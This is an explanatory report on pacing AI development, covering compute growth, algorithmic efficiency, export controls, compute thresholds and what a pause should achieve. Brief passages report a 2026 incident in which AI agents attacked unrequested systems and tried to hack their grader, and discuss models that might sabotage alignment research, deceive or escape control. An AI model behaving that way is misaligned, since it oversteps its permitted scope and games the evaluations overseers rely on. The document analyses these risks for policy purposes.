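# Slowing AI through chips, algorithms or institutions, and what a policy of buying time must specify

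## What drives AI progress and where policy can act on it

Slowing AI, or "pacing" it as many writers in 2026 prefer to say, means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. A government can do this by law, a company by its own decision, and several companies or states by agreement. The usual aim is to give safety researchers, regulators and the public more time to prepare for systems that could do great harm through misuse or by escaping human control. Some measures limit computing power, some limit research methods or the use of AI to do AI research, and others set rules and create bodies that can inspect developers and stop them. How much any of these measures can achieve depends on what makes AI improve.

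### The inputs to AI progress

The systems that most concern policymakers are large models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models with a program that processes vast amounts of text and other data and adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its output improves. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Both training and inference take compute, the computing power that specialised chips in data centres supply. Compute is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation, and a large training run can take more than 10^25 of them.

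Growth in compute accounts for much of AI's progress since 2010. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, puts the growth in training compute for notable AI systems at 350 million-fold over thirteen years. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models (the most capable of their day) grows about fivefold a year, while the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Training runs cannot outgrow the supply of chips forever, so growth in training compute will have to slow unless growth in chip supply speeds up.

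The final training run uses about a tenth of a developer's research compute, according to the policy essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, though that figure rests mainly on an estimate for one company in one year. Much of the rest goes to experiments and to generating artificial training data.

Experiments produce the second input, which is better methods for designing the network, training it, and then training it further ("post-training") to turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. The third input, data, is hard to separate from methods because filtering out bad text, like using a better algorithm, gives a developer a better model from the same chips.

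AI progress also depends on researchers' labour. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) cites a finding that OpenAI's staff has grown 1.6-fold a year. It also cites an estimate that gives researchers' labour about two-thirds of the weight in producing new methods at OpenAI, and experimental compute the remaining third. The paper's main model leaves labour out because it assumes that experiments are the bottleneck. AI systems that can do a researcher's work will speed up progress more if labour is scarce than if experiments are, because in the second case they will mostly be held up by a shortage of chips.

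Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI labour is already speeding up AI progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is making progress about twice as fast as it historically did. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace, plausibly due to AI, as a threshold, and the company said in its share-offering document that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the METR report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in that investigation.

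*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a GovAI paper by the economist Karthik Tadepalli, examines whether such a speed-up could sustain itself. AI progress can speed up AI research in two ways. More capable systems can take over more research tasks, and more efficient systems can do more work per chip on the tasks they already perform. Without extra chips or human staff, the acceleration sustains itself only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. This happens in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and the largest single source of uncertainty is how fast efficiency improves.

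### Effective compute

Chips and methods can substitute for each other, and researchers express this with the idea of effective compute: the compute that goes into a model multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used with it. In the notation of Whitfill and colleagues, C is training compute in FLOP, A is the algorithmic multiplier, and effective compute is A × C. If a new training recipe reaches the same capability with half the operations, A doubles, and a run of 10^25 FLOP is then worth 2 × 10^25 under the old recipe. The same conversion appears in Cotra's earlier forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, as AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) recounts. (The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group whose proposals for slowing AI were among the most detailed of 2026.)

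Effective compute is the product of training compute (C) and algorithmic efficiency (A), so their growth factors multiply. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve 3.5-fold, effective compute grows 17.5-fold. A rule that holds C constant does not stop A from rising.

Estimates of how fast A rises differ widely. The lower one, about 3.5-fold a year, comes from Whitfill and colleagues. They start from METR's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes with 50% success. To isolate the effect of compute, they compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share their methods. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, the horizon rose roughly as compute to the power 0.45, so a model with ten times the compute can handle tasks nearly three times as long. From 2019 to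 2025 the horizon doubled every seven months, a little over threefold a year. At that exponent, effective compute must have grown about fourteenfold a year. Training compute grew about fourfold a year, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 for methods.

The higher figure is roughly tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, "possibly even ten times or more", but cautions that other statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost an order of magnitude. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated an intermediate rate of about 6.3 times a year.

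Part of the gap comes from the choice of test. Lifland found that the compute needed for a fixed score usually fell 2.5- to 3.5-fold a year on text prediction and general-knowledge questions, but appeared to fall more than tenfold a year on mathematics and coding. Estimates also depend on the period and the stages of training they cover. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) contrasts the standard estimate of about threefold a year, which is based on models from 2012 to 2023 and on the main training run, with 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025 with post-training included. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a level that some model has already reached. It can be faster than progress at the frontier, where developers have no earlier model to learn from at the level they are trying to reach.

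Algorithmic progress is also hard to measure because some methods help large models much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers: a design that saves 10% at 10^20 FLOP might be worth a factor of four at 10^25. Measuring at only one size will therefore understate or overstate the gain. Epoch AI suspects that most of the improvement comes from better data. If so, "algorithmic progress" is a poor name for it, and a limit on algorithm research might affect less of it than intended. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. This figure is often cited in the same discussions, but it measures something else, because cheaper hardware and competition between sellers contribute to the fall as well as better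 methods.

The two headline estimates do not strictly contradict each other, but the difference between them is large for policy. The 95% interval around the figure of 3.5 runs from about 1.9 to 37 and rests on only two families of models. If a law covers training runs above 10^26 FLOP, then after two years of progress at 3.5-fold a year, a developer can match the capability of a run at that threshold with about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. At tenfold a year, 10^24 FLOP is enough. The catch-up rate matters most for such a law, and it is probably the faster rate. The difference also affects what a government would achieve by freezing training compute that would otherwise grow fivefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, methods supply about 44% of the growth in effective compute at the lower estimate and 59% at the higher. The freeze would therefore remove about 56% or 41% of that growth, and more if it also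 left less compute for the experiments that produce new methods.

### The instruments

Each input offers a place to intervene. The table groups the main instruments by what they restrain.

| What the measure restrains | Example | What it slows |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and training compute | US export controls on advanced AI chips for China | The size of training runs |
| Research compute | A cap of 15% on the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable | Experiments, and through them new methods |
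| Algorithms and AI-run research | A rule that companies may use AI in AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier | The feedback from AI into AI research |
| Institutions and norms | Outside evaluators with employee-like access inside AI companies | Steps that a developer cannot show to be safe |

Export controls are already government policy. Heim and colleagues describe their aim as hampering the development of frontier models in China, and argue that compute is easier to regulate than the other inputs because chips are physical, countable and made by very few firms. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes the 15% cap. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) includes the nine-month rule as one of four options. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September.

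Policymakers can also use different levers on the same target. A legislator could tax research compute instead of capping it, which would let the most valuable work continue if developers pay the tax, but would give less control over how much compute they use. The AI Futures Project adds that any design must also settle, among other things, whose authority backs the limit and who does the auditing.

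Several instruments belong in more than one row. A cap on research compute is a compute rule, and inspectors would enforce it by accounting for chips, but its purpose is to slow algorithmic progress. The case for it, according to *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, is that a limit on single training runs does not directly control the much larger amount of compute a company uses to look for better methods. Such a limit may still slow algorithmic progress somewhat, since certain advances only appear in very large models. The nine-month rule governs how people do research, but enforcing it also requires accounting for compute. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an auditor who cannot account for all of a company's compute cannot rule out that a forbidden model is running on the rest. Safety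 requirements also depend on compute controls, because a regulator that demands safeguards needs a sanction for developers who fail to provide them, and the obvious one is to stop large training runs.

### Pause, slowdown and conditional stop

A pause stops AI capability from increasing, either for a set time or until some condition is met. The AI Futures Project describes a simple version in which companies must spend all their compute on serving outside customers, leaving none for training or experiments. A slowdown lets capability keep rising, but more slowly. The same group's version of a slowdown would reserve at least 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research with published results, leaving about 5% for making models more capable.

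A conditional stop lets development run at full speed unless a developer fails a test. It might bar a company from training anything above a certain size until specified safeguards are in place, while a competitor that has them carries on. Lifland distinguishes unconditional limits, such as a 10% cap on research compute that applies throughout, from conditional ones that depend on a risk assessment or a capability threshold, and treats the two as ends of a spectrum. Policymakers have to specify how a pause ends and choose a rate for a slowdown. For a conditional stop, they need a test reliable enough to decide who may continue and a judge whom developers cannot pressure.

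"Pacing" can refer to any of these, and people who use the term disagree about its limits, so two supporters of pacing can want quite different laws. The AI Futures Project's first option for pacing is a temporary pause, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

### Calls for delay since 2022

The argument for buying time began among people working on AI safety, well before any company endorsed it. In a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez urged 40–60% of researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) to work on delay instead of technical problems, mainly by persuading the laboratories and building tests that would reveal dangerous behaviour. They reasoned that one year of delay gives every researcher in the field another year, and that the extra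 year is most valuable shortly before very powerful AI, when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones and use AI assistants to do it. They conceded that slowing the more careful laboratories might let a less careful one get there first, which one of the three thought was the strongest argument against them. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, published another letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*); the think tank IFP later put the number of signers at over 1,300. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development,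 so that the option would exist, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies must now slow the rate at which they improve their models. He had seen little sense in the 2023 pause, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, and nobody had a good answer for how they would use the extra time.

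## Stating what the extra time is for

Any government or company that wants to slow AI has to answer Amodei's question about how people would use the extra time before it chooses an instrument, because different uses have conflicting requirements. A cap on research compute may also leave safety researchers short of compute, and nobody can test a new model if the law forbids training one. The table lists six things to settle, each with an entry for a hypothetical policy.

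| What to write down | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether AI agents can do alignment research without sabotaging it |
| Range of capabilities | Models more capable than the best one in use today; weaker models stay unrestricted |
| Length | 12 months |
| Who works on what, with which models and compute | Company safety teams and outside researchers study today's best models, with half of the company's research effort |
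| Expected results | Monitoring that catches deliberately planted sabotage at an agreed rate |
| Ending condition | An outside evaluator confirms the results; failing that, a named authority decides at month 12 whether to extend |

Drafters who focus on what to forbid can overlook what researchers need. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is giving his own views, points out that if AI systems are to do much of the alignment research, the rules must leave enough compute to run them and allow access to capable enough models. He also wants a procedure for approving the next step once it is safe enough, repeated at each new level of capability. He thinks it is misleading to picture a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged. He concedes that a ban with no procedure for lifting it would be simpler, and might be worth having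 if further progress were extremely dangerous.

### Five purposes

Advocates of delay most often say the extra time is for alignment research. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, would use the time to get much better at interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), build stronger controls on AI systems, automate alignment research, and investigate individual cases of AI misbehaviour in depth.

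Much of this can start with today's models. Unlike the models of 2023, they are capable of serious deception and cyberattacks, as Amodei points out, so researchers can study these failures directly. Automated research gains more from stronger models, which do more of the work. Larsen and colleagues guessed in 2022 that a year of alignment research with AI assistants might be worth five to ten times as much as a year of research then.

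Some researchers doubt that stronger models would help with the hardest part. According to *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, certain problems need one person to think deeply and connect many ideas, which has historically taken decades. Trial and error works while each generation of AI is only a little stronger than the last, but it may fail once AI starts to improve itself rapidly. The record of theory without experiments is mixed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog post about a 2023 debate on pausing AI, Nora Belrose thought that the theoretical work done before capable models existed had led the field into dead ends. Daniel Filan replied that some of it had held up. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that people are not currently intelligent enough to solve the problem, and would use the time to make people smarter. Carlsmith expects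 this to take more than a decade if it requires altering biological brains.

Developers could also use the time to test each finished model before it helps build the next one. The AI Futures Project worries that models doing AI research could become able to sabotage it or to train their successors to share their goals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which companies could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that slow human work used to leave gaps between models automatically, and that automated research will close them. The testing requires that the stronger model already exist, that testers have access to it, and that their tests can detect the problem. A fixed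 waiting period ends whether or not the testers have finished, so drafters should also state what the testers must establish by then.

Companies can do security work without stronger models, and they would do best to finish it before such models exist. A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The AI Futures Project judges that American companies are far from able to stop a foreign state from stealing their weights, so a race to superhuman AI could give China the same capabilities almost immediately. A company that slows its research while speeding up its security work might even have a larger lead when it reaches superhuman AI. The work requires security engineers and stricter control of access to the weights, but little of the compute that a slowdown frees. It also helps protect the slowdown, because developers may feel forced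 to end it if a rival steals their latest methods.

Legislators, regulators and people who defend computer systems also need time. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, observes that passing a bill can take longer than producing a new generation of models. He adds that defenders may still be struggling with Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at hacking, when a freely downloadable equivalent appears. Most of their preparation can begin without stronger models, though defenders would benefit from trying a new model before attackers get it.

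Preparation requires a plan, and Astral Codex Ten found none in the six-month pause that the 2023 open letter requested. In the debate that followed, David Manheim proposed pausing until a regulator for frontier models was in place. Matthew Barnett warned that some temporary moratoria, such as certain bans on genetic engineering, had become permanent. A government that wants to pause until society is ready should therefore define readiness in advance.

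Finally, governments can use the time to negotiate an agreement that gains more time. Larsen and Dean expect their 15% cap on research compute to gain about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and would use it to put a more durable regime in place. Negotiators need a mandate, a willing counterpart and technical means of checking compliance, none of which depends on stronger models. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

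### How much time is enough

Amodei believes that if developers had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. This is partly because researchers can learn a lot from current models, and partly because he thinks careful choices about how to build and govern AI can make the risk very small. He considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he thinks developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

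Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts without argument that competent operation and moderate caution will be enough. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate for a company racing to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

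The AI Futures Project thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even after taking into account the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI. He calls those plans nebulous. Since the US lead over China is far shorter than the time he thinks researchers need, he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary.

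In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. Slowing to 50 km/h would leave the danger in place, he argues, so the driver has to stop. But a slower driver has more time to look for the edge, so the comparison favours stopping only if researchers cannot learn where the danger lies as they go.

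Häggström also calculates how much time Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would gain. If six more generations of models remain before an AI that Anthropic can no longer stop, the total is 6 × 14 = 84 days. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would gain 360 to 540 days, which falls within Amodei's year or two. Both totals are optimistic, because companies would keep working with their older models during each wait. Lifland estimates from modelling that the longer period would cause a delay of only two to five months.

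Carlsmith offers a way to judge how long a delay should last without first settling how hard alignment is. Every year of delay leaves people exposed to dangers that safe superintelligence might have removed. He estimates that about 0.75% of people die each year, and that the annual chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI is roughly 0.1%. Another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve this reduction each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades. If, hypothetically, a slowdown cut the risk by five points in its first year and by 0.05 points in its tenth, it would be worth starting but not worth continuing into the tenth year.

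Carlsmith also discusses a stricter calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counts only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom concludes that a delay of more than a few years would generally harm them, even if the initial risk were 99%, because the result depends on how fast the risk falls. A government can therefore ask anyone who proposes a delay of a given length how much they expect each further year to reduce the risk. There is no agreed measure of that rate for either Amodei's year or two or the AI Futures Project's many years.

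### Management and length

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that good management of a pause matters much more than its length. He has in mind a pause that a government imposes late, when AI systems can do most of the safety research. If more than half of a company's resources go to safety and AI makes research over ten times faster, the main limits on progress are how capable a model the managers can trust and how well people understand its findings. Kwa would rather have one year under Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, than three years under the average leader of an AI company.

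Kwa's managers would use the most capable models that are not yet misaligned, even if that meant avoiding the latest generation. They would monitor these models closely and use each safety result to make a somewhat stronger model safe to use. They would also keep outsiders from stealing their advances, since a thief who pulled ahead could force the pause to end. Kwa illustrates the choice of model with invented speeds and annual risks of existential catastrophe. The last two columns of the table show what his figures imply for a task that would take 20 years without AI.

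| Model | Speed-up of research | Risk per year | Time to finish the task | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 10× | 0.2% | 2 years | 0.4% |
| Stronger | 20× | 1% | 1 year | 1% |
| Strongest | 40× | 5% | 6 months | 2.5% |

By Kwa's figures, the weakest model does the job at the lowest risk, but only a two-year pause leaves time to use it. A longer pause therefore lets managers choose safer models, so length matters more than his comparison of length and management suggests. He argues for focusing on management because, by his guess, good managers might get over ten times as much safety research out of a pause as bad ones, while making a pause ten times longer would take immense political effort.

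A simple illustrative calculation supports his emphasis. The 12-month policy from the start of this section puts half of a company's effort into safety. Compare it with a 36-month pause in which the company puts in 4%, and suppose that AI makes the research ten times faster in both cases. Multiplying length, share and speed-up gives the equivalent in months of full effort without AI:

- 12 × 0.50 × 10 = 60 months
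- 36 × 0.04 × 10 = 14.4 months

The shorter pause yields about four times as much safety research. At a share of 4%, a pause would have to last twelve and a half years to produce as much. Larsen and Dean use the same share in their example of a compute disclosure, in which a company spends 64% of its compute on research that advances capabilities and 4% on research that does not.

The calculation assumes that doubling the effort doubles the results. If results grew only with the square root of effort, because researchers duplicated work or had to wait for one another, the totals would be about 85 and 72, and most of the advantage would disappear. For a problem that one person must think through over many years, the 36-month pause would be three times as good.

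Kwa lists several ways he could be wrong. Safety research might need humans because people cannot check an AI's work on it well enough, or AI might become dangerous before it speeds up research much. He thinks the evidence mostly rules out the second, since models have been improving at research skills faster than they have become misaligned. Amodei describes a 2026 incident that gives some reason for doubt. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the grader evaluating their performance. A manager who gave safety research to similar agents would have to catch such behaviour in work that is much harder to grade.

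### Delay without a stated use

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, thinks a pause shortly after GPT-4's release in 2023 would have achieved almost nothing useful. He tentatively suggests that a pause could be ten times more valuable once AI can help substantially with the problems people want to solve. He also worries that a pause with no concrete results would make a later one less likely. Astral Codex Ten reports that the organisers of a debate on pausing AI could not find anyone to argue for a simple six-month pause, though many participants had signed the 2023 letter calling for one.

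Leicht complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how to put it into practice. As a result, opponents accuse supporters of wanting things they do not want, and supporters claim benefits that pacing would not bring. Leicht expects politicians to try to slow AI anyway, once rapid progress or a series of accidents frightens them. Without better options, they might shut down a company or two, or ban the deployment of new models. He would prepare three kinds of measure and combine them in sequence: limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that developers must meet before going further, and limits on how much progress developers may make at a time.

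Leicht accepts that a slowdown need not address one specific risk. Slower progress would give defenders and institutions more time to react to whatever happens, and might spare the AI industry a harsher crackdown later. This is a reasonable purpose for a policy, but hard to judge unless the drafters also say which institutions are falling behind and what those institutions should have done by the time the slowdown ends.

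Supporters of early action reply to Davidson that one delay can build the capacity for the next. The AI Futures Project argues that early pacing sets a precedent and gives institutions practice. Waiting is also risky because a government may change its mind, or may recognise the moment to act only after AI has advanced beyond it. Members of the group disagree about whether aggressive pacing in August 2026 would have done much good, but all favoured trying something more moderate immediately. Lifland likewise values Anthropic's 14-day waiting period partly as practice.

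Davidson accepts that a pause today might make a future one more likely. Whether it does depends largely on what the participants achieve. A policy can include building capacity for later pauses among its purposes and specify the results it expects. For example, a pilot might aim to produce outside auditors who can establish within a week which models a company used for which research, or a tested procedure for stopping and restarting a training run. Anthropic's trial could help if its evaluators check whether the company kept each new model out of capabilities research for the full 14 days, and publish their findings. If nobody outside the company checks, regulators will learn little about how to enforce a 90-day period.

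## Limits on chips and on training compute

Existing laws and export rules that affect frontier AI mostly work through compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces its appeal to four properties. Compute is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. It is excludable, because a government or seller can keep chips from a particular buyer, whereas anyone who holds a dataset, method or trained model can copy it for others at almost no cost. It is quantifiable, so a law can specify a number of chips or operations, which no law can do for the quality of an idea. Its supply is concentrated, because only a few companies design advanced AI chips, manufacture them or build the machines that print their circuits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI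 Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a count of fewer than two dozen factories worldwide that could make chips below the 14-nanometre generation in 2023.

These properties help policymakers in three ways. The first is visibility, because a regulator knows who is building what if cloud companies and developers report large training runs. The second is influence over allocation, meaning who builds which AI systems and when. Sastry and colleagues list changing the overall pace of AI progress as one example. The third is enforcement, because an authority that controls access to chips can stop a developer who breaks the rules. The paper's nineteen authors disagree about which mechanisms are desirable. They warn that badly designed ones could expose private and commercial information or concentrate power, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing alone.

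### Export controls

Export controls are the most developed way to deny someone compute. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell China AI chips above a certain performance, and it tightened the limits a year later. The controls also cover the equipment used to make such chips. They affect who gets chips more than how many the world produces. A chip that Nvidia, the leading designer, cannot sell in China can go to a data centre elsewhere, so the controls slow Chinese developers but not American ones.

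In January 2026 the US government loosened its licensing rules for chips such as Nvidia's H200. It now reviews applications case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security requires that the buyer screen its own customers, that an independent laboratory test every shipment, and that the applicant list remote users from China and seven other places.

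According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive said that the shipments had stopped but did not explain why. China's government had meanwhile restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting its approval. Networked together and run at 40% of their top speed, those chips could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations a day.

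On November 19 the US government tightened the rules again to cover renting chips as well as buying them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to data centres worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use its chips to provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such compute have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. It also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for American companies. It repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced.

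Compute counts as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits each operation handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. Running at 40% of top speed, that many chips would take a little over a year to complete a 10^25 FLOP training run and less than six weeks to complete a 10^24 FLOP run. The limit applies to the total across linked data centres, though a Chinese company might still rent smaller blocks from unconnected operators.

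The rule is in force, but the Bureau is taking comments until January 19, 2027 and may revise it. Congress may go further. The House of Representatives had passed a bill on remote access, the Remote Access Security Act, by November, when *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) discussed its prospects. The bill had not become law by early December.

### What the export controls have achieved

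Analysts disagree about how well the controls work. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. That is around a million chips if each uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling. The three write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells the data behind the estimate, but some of their evidence is public. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records where a shipment goes next, while China records where the goods were made, so the gap suggests that goods travelled through other countries. Servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which suggests that many contain AI chips. Nanos and colleagues estimate the value visible in public statistics at $11 billion or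 more in 2026.

These statistics are better evidence of a large indirect trade than of the number of banned chips in it. The customs category includes ordinary servers, and part of the gap may be lawful, since the licensed H200s are made in Taiwan and pass through the United States on their way to China.

Belfield, whose work Ansari reviews, takes a more favourable view, judging the controls "mostly successful" and thinking that relatively few chips get through and that Chinese substitutes are years if not decades away. Cheung, reviewed in the same paper, instead describes Chinese chips approaching parity with recent Western designs, and Chinese models that match leading American ones within months. Yoon and colleagues use a game-theoretic model to argue that the strictest controls may not be the most effective. In the model, very strict controls push the rival country to develop its own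 chips faster, and very lax ones allow persistent evasion. China's conduct in 2026 fits the model only partly, because its government kept promoting domestic chips even while Washington was willing to sell it H200s.

None of these estimates shows how many months the controls have delayed Chinese models, which is what someone designing a slowdown would most like to know. They do suggest that a government can quickly make compute harder to get. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and add that banks have paused loans for related data centres.

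### Reporting by cloud providers and developers

Export controls do not constrain domestic developers, but a government can require these developers, or the cloud companies that rent chips to them, to report large training runs. Cloud companies already record, for billing, how many chips each customer uses, for how long and with what network connections. A company could add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approached a legal limit, without looking at the customer's code or data.

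Software can also recognise AI training from signals such as power draw and network traffic. Ansari reports that it was right 95% of the time in tests on ten kinds of model. Those tests did not include customers trying to disguise their work, and nobody has tested that case systematically. Cloud records also miss companies that own their data centres, and each provider sees only part of a run that a customer splits across several providers.

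President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first American attempt at such a system. It called for developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when they trained large models. It also covered any computing cluster with fast internal connections that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, a speed at which a run of 10^26 FLOP would in theory take just under twelve days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari still considers it a useful precedent because it showed that governments can administer this kind of reporting, although nobody found out how accurate the reports would be when a developer had something to hide. Export rules have since introduced a related duty, requiring data centres to investigate who owns their customers.

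The European Union's AI Act sets a lower compute threshold, 10^25 FLOP, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. The developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model does not belong in this class, and the European Commission can also include models below the threshold. The EU relies on developers to report their own figures, as the 2023 order did, and has no independent technical means of checking them.

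### How a fixed threshold erodes

As methods improve, a fixed compute threshold gradually stops covering the models its drafters had in mind. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, a capability that needed 10^25 FLOP at the start needs 10^25 / g^t after t years. The requirement falls to 10^24 FLOP after ln 10 / ln g years, which is about 1.8 years if methods improve 3.5-fold a year and one year at tenfold. At the catch-up rates of 16- to 60-fold a year that MIRI published, it would take seven to ten months.

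The AI Act became law in August 2024. If training a model took 10^25 FLOP then, a developer could match it by December 2026 with about 5 × 10^23 FLOP at the 3.5-fold rate, or 5 × 10^22 at the tenfold rate. Training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The true 2026 figures may be higher than these estimates, because some new methods save much less compute in small runs than in large ones.

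At the same time, the largest training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. Legislators who want to keep a threshold up to date have to decide what it should track. The table starts from 10^25 FLOP and compares a threshold that follows a fixed level of capability with one that follows the largest runs, assuming those runs keep growing fivefold a year.

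| Years after the start | Fixed capability, methods improve 3.5-fold a year | Fixed capability, methods improve tenfold a year | Largest runs, compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 8.2 × 10^23 | 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 2.3 × 10^23 | 10^22 | 1.25 × 10^27 |

Even at the slower rate of improvement, the two kinds of threshold differ by a factor of more than 5,000 after three years. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly. This makes sense if the law is meant to cover the most advanced models. If it is meant to keep a particular dangerous capability from spreading, the threshold has to fall, and it will soon cover universities and ordinary businesses. Puri, whom Ansari also cites, warns that a threshold low enough to stop attacks with small models would disrupt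 a lot of harmless work. The Act allows its threshold to be changed but contains no formula for doing so.

### Distillation and compute at the time of use

Developers can also make a model more capable without adding much to its training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos, in work that Ansari summarises, describe a developer that trains a "teacher" model above the threshold, never releases it, and then trains a smaller "student" to imitate it, a technique called distillation. Suppose the teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the student 5 × 10^24. If the law counts only the compute used to train models that reach the market, the student is at half the EU threshold and escapes the extra duties. Legislators could close this loophole by applying the law from the start of training, or by adding the teacher's compute to the student's. The loophole is harder to close when the student learns from another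 company's model, because the student's developer may not know how much compute went into the teacher.

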